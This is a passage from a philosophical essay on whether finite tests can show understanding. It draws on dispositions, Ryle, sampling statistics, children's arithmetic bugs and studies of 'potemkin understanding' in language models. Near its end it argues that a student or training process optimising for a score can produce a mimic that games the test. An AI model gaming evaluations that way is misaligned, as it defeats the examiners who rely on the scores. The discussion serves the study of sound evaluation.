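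Suppose Anna and Ben each write everything they know about the tub in a notebook. Anna's lists the answers to all 729 questions, and Ben's contains only the map. They will get the same marks on any exam drawn from those questions. If understanding consists of abilities, an examiner who suspects that Anna doesn't understand has to find something Ben can do that she can't, such as correcting the notebook after an electrician rewires the heater. If understanding is what gives people those abilities, the examiner might look inside the notebooks instead.

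An examiner cannot look inside a student's head, but she can find out indirectly what is in it. She can ask to see the working or time the answers. Ben should take longer over questions that make him follow more arrows, while Anna, if she has memorised the rows equally well, should take about the same time over each question. If the candidate is a computer program, an engineer may be able to inspect how it arrives at its answers. For a simple simulation of a spring, this would mean reading a few lines of code.

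But the examiner has to know what to look for. Doctors had to study people who were ill before they could say what a blood test should detect, and we would have to study people who perform well before we could say which internal features indicate understanding. There may be no single feature that everyone who understands shares. De Regt's physicists used pictures, mechanical models and equations, and an examiner who looked only for pictures would have failed some very good physicists. So evidence about the ground could correct an exam in particular cases, but it is hard to see how it could replace performance altogether.

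Hubert and Malfatti imagine physicists who have a very accurate theory with 23 fundamental constants, numbers that they can measure but not explain. A thousand years later, other physicists find a theory that makes exactly the same predictions with only three. Hubert and Malfatti think it would be odd to deny that the later theory gives better understanding. If they are right, two groups of physicists could predict the same result for every experiment, and one group would still understand more. This may not show that understanding is more than an ability, because the later physicists can presumably explain with three numbers what used to take 23. But it is a problem for tests that ask only for predictions, which is one reason to ask for explanations as well.

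The idea of a ground has a clearer advantage when something prevents a person from performing. If a stroke took away a woman's speech and writing, few of her friends would conclude that she had stopped understanding how engines work. If her understanding is the ground of her abilities, it may be intact even though she can't show it. Someone who thinks that the abilities constitute understanding has to say that she still has them and lacks only suitable circumstances. This is reasonable to say of a swimmer in handcuffs, but less plausible when the obstacle is damage to the person's own brain.

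If understanding is the ground of the abilities, then step 1 is false as it stands, but most of the argument still holds. Anna can still imitate the symptoms, and she still has a reason to. The conclusion then applies only to tests that mark answers, and an examiner who could examine the ground directly could avoid it. This may be possible even if the abilities constitute understanding. An engineer can often tell from the drawings what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it, and it isn't obvious why a person's abilities should be different.

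## How an ability is observed, and whether its range is open

According to step 2 of the argument, we can observe an ability only in performance. An engineer who judges a bridge from its drawings seems to be a counterexample. Performance also shows less than step 2 suggests. Asking Ben to explain the tides is the obvious way to find out whether he can, but it is too simple to assume that he has the ability if and only if he would succeed when asked.

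### When the answer and the ability come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states the assumption in its general form. An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Most philosophers now reject this simple conditional analysis because of counterexamples known as masks, finks and mimics, each of which has a counterpart in exams.

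A mask keeps a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass packed in foam would survive a knock, but it is as fragile as it was before. Panic in an exam can mask a student's understanding in the same way. Ben's mind goes blank at the first question about the tides, but he explains them easily to a friend on the bus home. A question in a language he reads badly would also mask his understanding.

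A fink creates or destroys a disposition under the conditions that should reveal it. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before they touch. The wire would carry a current if a conductor touched it, but until one approaches it is dead. An exam question can likewise produce the understanding it is meant to test. Suppose Anna has to compare the moon's pull on the near side of the earth with its pull on the far side. She has never thought about this, and as she works through it she sees for the first time why there are tides. Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor approaches. Ben loses his understanding in a similar way if a wrong answer on a multiple-choice paper persuades him to give up the right explanation.

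The philosopher David Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that when two things come together, the meeting may change the dispositions of either or both. An oral exam can do this, since an examiner who sees a student struggling may start to give hints, and the questions may teach the student. A question that teaches Anna about the tides does no harm if the examiner only wants to know whether she understands them by the time she leaves the room. But Barman and colleagues propose to measure teaching by comparing a test before a lesson with a test after it, and some of the improvement may come from the first test.

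Lewis's example of a mimic is a styrofoam dish within earshot of someone who hates styrofoam. The dish isn't disposed to break when struck, but striking it makes a distinctive sound, and if he hears that sound he will tear the dish apart. Anna would be a mimic of this sort if a tutor whispered the answers into her earpiece. Her rehearsed answers are a less exact match because they come from her own memory, but they imitate understanding just as well. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle describes a boy who correctly answers a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle adds that a sleepwalker, or sometimes even a parrot, could produce any single intelligent performance by accident.

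According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing the dispositions more carefully. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck. By the same reasoning, Ben can explain the tides on a bus but not in an exam hall. That description might suit an employer who needs people to answer questions under pressure, but it would be strange to conclude that Ben stops understanding the tides whenever he enters the hall.

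Lewis instead looks for an intrinsic property, such as the free electrons in a live wire, that would help produce the response if the object kept it for long enough. This deals with finks, because a dead wire has no such property until the device acts. To deal with mimics, he adds that the response must come about through a direct and standard process. Anna's memorised answers presumably don't come about that way, but an examiner who reads only the answers can't check how she produced them.

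In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that similar problems affect any account of an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Adding "in suitable circumstances" helps, but then the examiner has to know which circumstances are suitable. Schools act on this when they give a nervous pupil a separate room, collect phones and write new questions every year. A mark is evidence of an ability only for someone who also knows a good deal about how the student earned it.

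### One ability with many tracks

"He would succeed if asked" also does not specify the question. Ryle calls a disposition single-track if it shows itself in nearly the same way every time, as a pipe smoker's habit does. Many dispositions show themselves in more varied ways, and philosophers call these multi-track. A hard object, for example, resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Jane Austen had to show the pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice* in many different situations, because no single kind of act would have captured it.

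Ryle treats understanding as part of knowing how, and so as multi-track, meaning that it shows in more than one kind of action. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can tie one, but she can also see what a pupil is doing wrong, or work out from a bad knot which step he missed. What people say may, on its own, be weak evidence of what they believe or understand. Ryle imagines a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold but stays near the edge and calls his children back from the middle. Similarly, a student might recite that the tides follow the moon and then plan to cross the same stretch of sand at noon every day for a week, even though low tide comes later each day.

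The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle among those who explicitly endorsed the simple conditional analysis. That reading fits his remarks on brittle glass better than his remarks on people. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post, quotes Julia Tanney's warning against reading Ryle as offering to translate mental terms into a series of conditionals.

Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that a single conditional describes a disposition adequately only if it is true, other things being equal, of everything that has the disposition and covers every occasion on which the disposition shows itself. No single conditional meets both requirements for fragility. "It would break if someone hit it with a hammer" doesn't cover a glass that a soprano shatters. "It would break if stressed", where stress includes everything that ever breaks a fragile thing, may be false of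 a fragile vase, because moving the vase to a warmer room counts as stress and the vase might easily survive it.

The same dilemma arises for Ben. "He would answer correctly if asked about the moon's distance" does not cover his explanation of the tides to his sister. "He would answer correctly if asked anything about the tides" is false, because he does not know why some bays have much higher tides than others.

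Vetter then argues that narrower dispositions have the same problem. Even the disposition to break if struck has infinitely many tracks, because someone can strike a glass with a force of 1.01 newtons, or 8.35, or 142.56, and the glass may break at one force but not another. She concludes that all but the most contrived dispositions are infinitely multi-track.

*Vetter on multi-track dispositions* (2025) objects that Vetter doesn't address when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same one. Examiners face this question whenever they add up marks. Predicting weaker tides and correcting a classmate's diagram may be exercises of one ability or of two separate skills, and success at one is good evidence about the other only if they are connected. A natural answer is that they are exercises of one ability if the same thing in Ben produces both, but a mark sheet doesn't show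 whether it does.

### Ryle's twenty sums

Ryle thinks we can test abilities despite this variety. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's eye, and we wonder whether he was lucky. We can watch whether he stays close to the centre when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listen to the advice he gives the man next to him. No single sign is decisive, but "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" generally puts the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

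Later in *The Concept of Mind*, he applies this to understanding an argument. He admits that we can't specify how many tests a person must pass, or which ones, to count as having understood it perfectly, but he holds that a finite set of tests can be enough. To find out whether a boy can do long division, we would want more than one correct answer, but we would be satisfied after twenty if the sums were well varied and new to him. A teacher who watched him work would be satisfied sooner, and sooner still if he could justify his steps, though many boys who can do long division can't do that.

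There are 810,000 ways to divide a four-digit number by a two-digit one, so twenty sums are a tiny fraction of what the boy is supposed to be able to do. They can be enough to test him because the procedure has only a few steps to get wrong. A boy who forgets to write a zero when the divisor doesn't fit will correctly get 438 when he divides 6,570 by 15, but he will get 48 instead of 408 when he divides 6,120 by 15. One sum with such a zero in its answer is enough to reveal his mistake, which twenty sums without one would miss, however hard they were.

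Hills, by contrast, says that understanding why extends beyond any list of cases. She and Ryle needn't disagree, because she is describing what the ability covers and he is describing how much evidence we need that someone has it. Ten minutes of conversation can convince us that a colleague speaks Italian, though nobody could list every sentence the colleague can say. So the open range Hills describes doesn't by itself make a finite test inadequate.

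Höhl reports, from conversations with educators, that they want to measure understanding without a clear concept of it. Ryle would probably worry less, since he thinks people can apply a concept well without being able to define it, just as they can find their way around their own parish without being able to draw a map of it. A good teacher with one pupil can rely on that skill and make decisions as she goes along, but someone who writes a standard test for a million pupils has to make those decisions in advance.

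Ryle's confidence also depends on the boy's not having prepared for those particular sums. He sees the danger more clearly for character than for ability. He thinks we can test someone at long division, but can't test him for conceit if he recognises the test, because he would have a motive to respond in a particular way. But Anna has a motive too, and if she gets the twenty sums in advance, her answers no longer show much. Ryle does mention people who pretend to abilities, including a "double-bluffer" who has learned how others expose pretenders and avoids giving himself away. He thinks such people are hard to detect, but not that they make detection impossible in general.

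### What "open-ended" can mean

Step 3 of the argument is that the performances that show understanding are open-ended. If this means only that there are infinitely many of them, it is often true but doesn't help the argument. The block on the ramp can rest at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many questions about it. But Vetter's glass has infinitely many tracks too, and a manufacturer can still find out how fragile his glasses are by hitting some of them. The argument doesn't require infinity either, since Anna can pass a twenty-question exam on the hot tub from memory even though there are only 729 questions of the usual kind about it. A larger range would make this harder for her, because memorising answers helps less when an examiner has more questions to choose from, unless she knows which ones are coming.

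"Open-ended" could also mean that the context decides which tasks are relevant. Predicting what coffee would do in a spacecraft matters for an astronaut but not for a waiter. An examiner therefore has to say what sort of understanding she is testing, and for what purpose. Doing so removes most of the difficulty, so this dependence on context is a good reason to distrust vague tests but not all finite ones.

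On a more demanding reading, nobody can list the tasks beforehand, even by giving a rule that generates them. Infinite sets often have such a rule. A short computer program could print questions about ramps forever, but nobody could write one that prints every situation in which it matters that we owe assistance to the very needy. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey, and presumably neither has his driving examiner, yet the driver is not unprepared for it.

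The argument depends on this last reading. A mimic is possible whenever an ability covers more than the test does, which is nearly always. But the conclusion is about every finite test, including one that uses a rule to generate new tasks each time. If the rule covered every relevant task, a student who could reliably handle the tasks it produced would have the ability, unless she had an enormous memory. A mimic without such a memory can do well on the test only if some relevant kinds of task fall outside the rule. She can then learn every kind the rule covers and still be unable to do the others.

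Step 3 is therefore true of some subjects and not others. If the examiner only wants to know what a given hot tub would do, she can list every question, and step 3 is false. If she also wants to know whether Ben can repair the tub or explain it to a child, the list is much harder to complete. With charity or the causes of a war, it is hard to see how anyone could even begin to complete it. (Any finite set of answers also fits many different rules, a puzzle that philosophers associate with Wittgenstein, but this affects every inference from past behaviour and not tests in particular.)

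### Looking inside

The word "only" in step 2 is easier to challenge for machines than for people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations AI systems perform internally. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to argue that language models do more than imitate patterns of words. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it, each with its own internal sign.

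| What the model understands | Internal sign |
|---|---|
| A concept | A "feature", an internal pattern that responds to many different descriptions of the same thing |
| The state of the world | Connections between features that represent facts and keep track of changes |
| A principle | A compact "circuit" that connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorise |

The last of these is the difference between Ben's map and Anna's list. For a long time, some networks seem only to memorise their training examples, and then they abruptly start to get new examples right. This is called grokking. The network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as Anna's notebook would if she replaced her 729 rows with Ben's twelve entries. An examiner who used only the training examples might notice no change, but a few new questions would reveal it, as would looking inside the network.

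Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on concepts in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active in response to pictures of the bridge and to text that referred to it, even indirectly and in different languages. To rule out a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, the team checked when it was most active. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present, though related things could activate it weakly.

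A feature could pass both checks and still have no effect on the model's behavior. To test for an effect, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model, which normally answered that it had none, now answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. It also kept bringing conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

The feature affects what the model writes and resembles what Strevens calls grasping a property, because it lets the model recognise the same thing under many descriptions. The experiment doesn't show that the model understands why the bridge stays up, or what would happen if a cable snapped. Beckmann and Queloz point out that cruder mechanisms keep operating alongside more sophisticated ones. So even if researchers found a circuit for the relevant principle, they would still have to check that the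 model used it to produce the answer.

Newer work connects such internal signs with performance. Beckmann and Queloz report that Williams (2026), like Yetman (2025), thinks a feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's robust behaviour concerning that thing and the model's use of it explains why the model succeeds at its tasks. A defender of step 2 can therefore reply that an internal structure counts as understanding only because of what it enables. If a surgeon found a perfect diagram of the hot tub in Ben's brain, but it had no influence on anything he said or did, nobody would call it his understanding of the tub. Templeton and colleagues also had to read what the model wrote to find out what their feature did.

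The reply seems right about what makes a structure count as understanding, but it doesn't follow that we can detect understanding only in performance. If researchers tested many models and established that a certain kind of circuit reliably produces correct answers to unfamiliar what-if questions, they could look for that kind of circuit in the next model before asking it any questions, much as the engineer reads the drawings of a bridge.

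So step 2 is false if it means that we can have no evidence of what a candidate can do until that candidate performs. It is more plausible if it means that we need somebody's performance to judge how good the internal evidence is. This matters more for language models than for Ben, because researchers can record and alter the computations that produce a model's answers.

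## What a finite test shows when nobody has prepared for it

According to step 4 of the argument, a mimic can pass any finite test. This is true in the sense that, for every test, however long, somebody could have learned exactly the right answers. But it doesn't follow that one mimic could pass every test. If the examiner chooses his questions after Anna has finished revising, and nobody tells her what they are, she has to be ready for nearly all the tests he might set.

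### Questions drawn at random

Suppose the examiner has a fixed range of questions and draws each one at random. Let p be the proportion of the whole range that Anna would get wrong. She gets any one question right with probability 1 − p, so her chance of getting n of them right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If she would get at least 1% of the range wrong, her chance of answering n randomly chosen questions all correctly is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. So answering all 299 correctly shows, with 95% confidence, that her error rate over the range is below 1%. A boy who gets all of Ryle's twenty long divisions right has shown only that he would get fewer than 14% of such sums wrong, with the same confidence.

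The formula does not include the size of the range, so the examiner needs 299 questions whether he has a million to choose from or infinitely many. But the number of answers Anna has to learn grows with the range. To have even a one-in-twenty chance of full marks, she has to know 99% of the answers, which is 990,000 if there are a million questions.

"95% confidence" means that someone with an error rate of 1% or more would get full marks at most one time in twenty. If a thousand people with an error rate of exactly 1% took the test, about fifty would get every question right. The 95% is not the chance that a particular person with full marks has an error rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how many mimics take the test, and there should be few if nobody has had a reason to prepare.

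People who understand a subject still make slips, so a test that demands perfection will fail some of them. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber shows how to allow for this. He counts someone as having a general ability if she would answer more than half of all possible questions correctly, but passes her only if she gets three quarters of a random sample right. The chance that someone without the ability passes a test of k questions is then less than e^(−k/16). For 100 questions that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. Other thresholds work too, as long as there is a gap between them, but a narrower gap requires more questions.

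These calculations don't cover questions outside the range. A child may get 299 subtractions right and still not see that she has to subtract to work out her change in a shop. The calculations also give every mistake the same weight, though the few questions that someone gets wrong may be the ones that matter most. The observer who thought the hot tub's heater needed only the pump would get 702 of the 729 questions right, so an examiner who drew twenty at random would miss her mistake nearly half the time, though he could find it with one question if he suspected it.

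### Mistakes that follow a rule

A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 58 − 32 right, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2. She will also answer 26 for 52 − 38, where the right answer is 14. Like the missing zeros in long division, her mistake shows only in certain problems, here the ones that need borrowing.

Many errors in arithmetic are systematic in this way. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) found that students are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher thought he was answering at random. When a problem asked how far a family would travel in all if they had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go, he answered 3,191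 instead of 4,803. He had done the sum on scratch paper, so his teacher concluded that he couldn't do word problems either.

The table shows the answers that three faulty procedures, which Brown and Burton called bugs, give for four subtractions. The second child writes the lower number too far to the left, so she subtracts 130 instead of 13. The third borrows ten when she needs it but forgets to take one from the next column.

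| Problem | Correct | Smaller from larger | Lined up on the left | Borrows without paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 14 | 24 |
| 185 − 13 | 172 | 172 | 55 | 172 |
| 452 − 38 | 414 | 426 | 72 | 424 |

The first problem reveals none of these bugs, while the last reveals all three. The teacher can also tell from a wrong answer to the last problem which bug the student has. Brown and colleagues give a more elaborate example, 15,300 − 9,522, for which different bugs produce roughly thirty different answers. They add that a student can have several misconceptions and still get a particular problem right.

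Choosing such problems takes skill. Brown and colleagues wrote a computer game called BUGGY, in which teachers try to work out what an imaginary student is doing wrong. One team saw that the student made 17 + 5 equal 13, and tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that, whenever a column came to more than nine, the student wrote down the sum of that total's digits. This rule gives 13, 15 and 23 for the three problems, but so does adding up every digit in the problem. The game then had the team predict the student's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the student's answer was 15. The team had chosen problems too much like the first one, which is easy to do when one already has a theory.

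An examiner who relies on a list of bugs also needs the list to be fairly complete. According to Brown and VanLehn, the team's diagnostic programs analysed thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. Yet Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Subtraction has few steps and researchers have studied it closely, so nobody should expect to do better with a subject like the causes of a war. A test can still catch a child whose bug isn't on the list, since it only has to show that something is wrong. But if she gets everything right, the examiner can rule out only the bugs that would have caused a mistake on one of his questions.

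### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of why short tests can work. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation f of the concept gives each string the value 1 if it treats the string as valid and 0 if it does not. There is one correct interpretation, f*, and a set F_h of interpretations that people might have. A set of strings S is a keystone set if

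for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*,

and S is minimal, so that leaving out any member would let some misunderstanding through. In other words, a person can get every question in S right only by understanding the concept. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when they should have five, seven and five, will be wrong about haiku in a predictable way, and one good example will reveal it.

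If the three bugs in the table were the only ways to misunderstand subtraction, 52 − 38 and 185 − 13 would together form a keystone set, because each catches a child whom the other misses. So would 452 − 38 by itself. In learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, the size of the smallest such set is called the teaching dimension, which here is 1. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, who studied it in the 1990s, gave it that name because a teacher can use the same examples to convey a concept to a learner choosing among a known set of possibilities.

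Well-chosen examples can do far more than random ones. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 60, and a pupil knows only that it lies between 1 and 100. A teacher can show her the pass mark by saying that 59 fails and 60 passes. If the pupil sees random marks instead, she will need 150 of them on average before both of these have come up.

All this depends on F_h being small. If people could misunderstand a concept in every conceivable way, then for any string the examiner left out, someone could be wrong about that string and right about all the others, so the only keystone set would be X itself. Real children don't get 452 − 38 wrong and every other subtraction right, though Step 4 seems so plausible because we can always imagine someone who does. A finite test can therefore show that an unprepared person understands, provided the examiner knows roughly how people misunderstand.

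The Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992, puts this idea into practice. It is a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics with no calculations, and most of its wrong answers are common beliefs about motion. One question asks about a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each pushes on the other with the same force, but many students say that the truck pushes harder. Physics teachers were shocked that students who could solve textbook problems did badly. When Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, one student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught her or the way she thought about these things.

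The inventory isn't a keystone set in the strict sense. Each question has five options, so someone who guesses on all thirty will get about six right, and a student can choose the right option for a bad reason. Researchers have also disputed whether the questions measure a single concept of force, because students' answers to related questions correlate less closely than one would expect. Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun later suggested that a student who scores above 85% can count as a confirmed Newtonian thinker. That threshold is a sensible compromise, but a student can pass it and still believe that the truck pushes harder.

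### Machines that misunderstand differently

A keystone set that works for people may not work for machines, because machines may misunderstand a concept in ways no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a language model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a human keystone set correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

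They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, zero-sum games and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first had to define the concept, and the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

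For concepts that the models had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Classifying has the highest rate but the lowest share of errors, because its rate is on a different scale. Random guessing classifies half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for pure chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the examples wrong. Random guessing can't produce a sonnet, so the researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, and the models failed at those tasks 40% of the time.

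A definition is a poor keystone even for people, since Anna can recite one. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than one question, just as we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing she understands it. So they also ran a simulation in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they checked whether it could classify ten more. The extra questions improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model that gets 90% of such questions right will get ten in a row only about a third of the time.

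The experiment also lacks a human comparison group. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't. But people might well fail some of the other tasks too. In one, the model had to invent a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, but there were only nine. For the psychological biases, the models had to judge Reddit posts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three experts. A person could understand those biases well and still disagree with the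 experts.

The second procedure needs no experts. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it then wrote five more questions on the same concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The researchers also had the model put a subtle error into some answers, to catch a model that marked everything correct. The grades were wrong, or inconsistent with the model's own answers, about 31% of the time. Doubling that figure gives a potemkin rate of 0.62. In one example, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong.

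Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound, because a model may also approve of a wrong answer. That would be right if every disagreement came from misunderstanding the concept, but a model could also misread a question it had worded badly or make a mistake in a calculation. In a simpler check, the models only had to recognise their own examples of the 32 concepts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored an almost perfect 0.03 on this check, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a poor 0.61. On the procedure that produced the 0.62, o3-mini did much worse than Claude, with 0.66 against 0.36. The two measures can hardly both track how well a model understands concepts in general.

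These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The logical point still applies to newer models. An examiner who gives a machine a test designed for people is assuming that the test would catch any misunderstanding the machine has. Mancoridis and colleagues say that the test is valid if machines and people can misunderstand in exactly the same ways, but machines' misunderstandings could differ from people's as long as the questions caught them all. Examiners could try to catalogue machines' misunderstandings, as Brown and Burton did for children. This would be harder, because new models keep appearing, and because a keystone set is defined for learners who each have one fixed interpretation, which a model that writes a line and then rejects it doesn't seem to have.

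### A table too large for the universe

Some imaginary mimics could pass every test of a certain length, whatever questions the examiner asked. The best known is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block is criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

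When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far, until the hour is up. Whatever the judge says, the machine will answer as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It works like the 729-row table, but covers all conversation, and random questions can't expose it because it has an answer to every one.

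Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his play is really theirs. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. But it is hard to see how that could help an examiner, since Block stipulates that everything the machine types makes sense.

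Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible but says it wouldn't fit in the universe. *GAZP vs. GLUT* calculates that a table of all conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of only 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Most would be gibberish, so Shieber makes a more careful estimate that allows for how predictable English is.

He first estimates how much information the universe could store. If every region 10⁻³⁵ metres across held one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The universe within our reach has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. That number exceeds 10²⁰⁰ when n reaches about 670, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute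 of talk. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a conversation of under five minutes would still be long enough.

The calculation also needs the sampling argument, because a machine could easily store good answers to the few questions that a judge actually asks. But if the judge chooses the questions at random and the machine does well, it could probably have answered a large share of all the questions he might have asked, and no table could hold that many answers. Shieber claims that Block's machine is no reason to deny that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, provided we accept a proof with a tiny chance of error and some weak assumptions about physics. He doesn't claim to have shown that passing is sufficient.

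This seems right, and it rules out mimics that rely on memory alone. If a machine passes a long enough test with random questions, it must have a more compact way of producing answers than storing them all, as Ben does with his map. But a compact method need not be understanding. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Someone who typed that everybody had laughed at her might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The program fooled people who weren't trying to catch it out, though it would soon have failed on random questions. A program that simulates springs would last much longer, unless some of the questions required explanations.

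Shieber also points out that the result convinces only the person who asked the questions. Anyone else who reads the conversation can't tell whether the questions were random or whether the machine's programmers knew them beforehand. He compares this to a "cooked demo", a demonstration that goes well because the presenter sticks to questions the program can handle.

### An examiner who only checks for consistency

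Most of these examiners have to know the right answers, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes one who needs to know only how the answers should relate to each other. The idea comes from the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that one mountain is higher than another and 50% to the claim that it isn't. We can treat these as the prices, 70p and 50p, at which the model will trade tickets that pay £1 if the claim is true. A trader sells the model one ticket of each kind for £1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader keeps 20p without needing to know which mountain is higher.

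Dragonevskiy says that a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit of more than ε per unit staked. In the example, the trader makes 10p per ticket, or 0.1. With k = 2, he can compare a claim with its denial, or with the same claim in other words. With k = 3, he can also check whether a model that answers that A is higher than B, and B higher than C, also answers that A is higher than C. Checking all combinations of a fixed size is manageable. Checking for complete consistency is NP-complete, so no known method can always do it in a reasonable time when there are many claims. Dragonevskiy concludes that people and machines can be consistent only up to some level, and that understanding, defined this way, therefore comes in degrees.

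This adds two things to the examiners discussed so far. First, each result includes how powerful the examiner was, so nobody can mistake a pass at k = 2 for a pass at every level. Second, the trader looks for the worst set of answers he can find, whereas random sampling estimates the average quality of the answers. He may therefore find a rare but telling mistake that a random sample would miss, provided it produces an inconsistency he is powerful enough to detect.

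Dragonevskiy tried this on four small language models. When all the questions had the same format, the trader's median profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 minimum Dragonevskiy had set beforehand for continuing the project. But when the trader could bet on the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, he made between 0.02 and 0.15 on average. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median loss on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers was above 0.4.

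Part of the reason may be that language models learn to predict what people write. If people who write in one style usually assert a claim and people who write in another usually deny it, a model that predicts both groups perfectly will give the claim a high probability in one style and a low one in the other. Dragonevskiy proves that a trader can then profit from the difference, and that more data of the same sort won't remove the difference. A student who has read two textbooks that disagree would have the same problem if she answered each question from whichever book it reminded her of.

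However, consistency is much easier to achieve than understanding. A model that gives every claim a probability of 50% is perfectly consistent but gives us no information about which claims are true, and some of the models that Dragonevskiy trained to resist the trader ended up doing this. The larger models in the first experiment may be consistent partly because they are extremely confident about nearly everything. As Dragonevskiy admits, the trader can't make any money from a flat-earther whose beliefs all fit together. The shaman in the café, who thinks he spilled the coffee by willing it, might do equally well. To catch either of them, the examiner needs at least a few questions he knows the answers to.

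## What happens when the score is the target

An examiner can learn a lot from a few questions if nobody has prepared for them. But according to step 5 of the argument, an optimizer such as a student or a training process will prepare, and will produce a mimic whenever that is the easier way to score well.

This is related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a version in which a proxy measure is no longer useful once it becomes a goal in itself. Taken literally, that is false. Every learner driver aims to pass the driving test, and the test still keeps many dangerous drivers off the road. The claim in step 5 is narrower, because the damage depends on how hard mimicry is.

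### An answer key in 101 attempts

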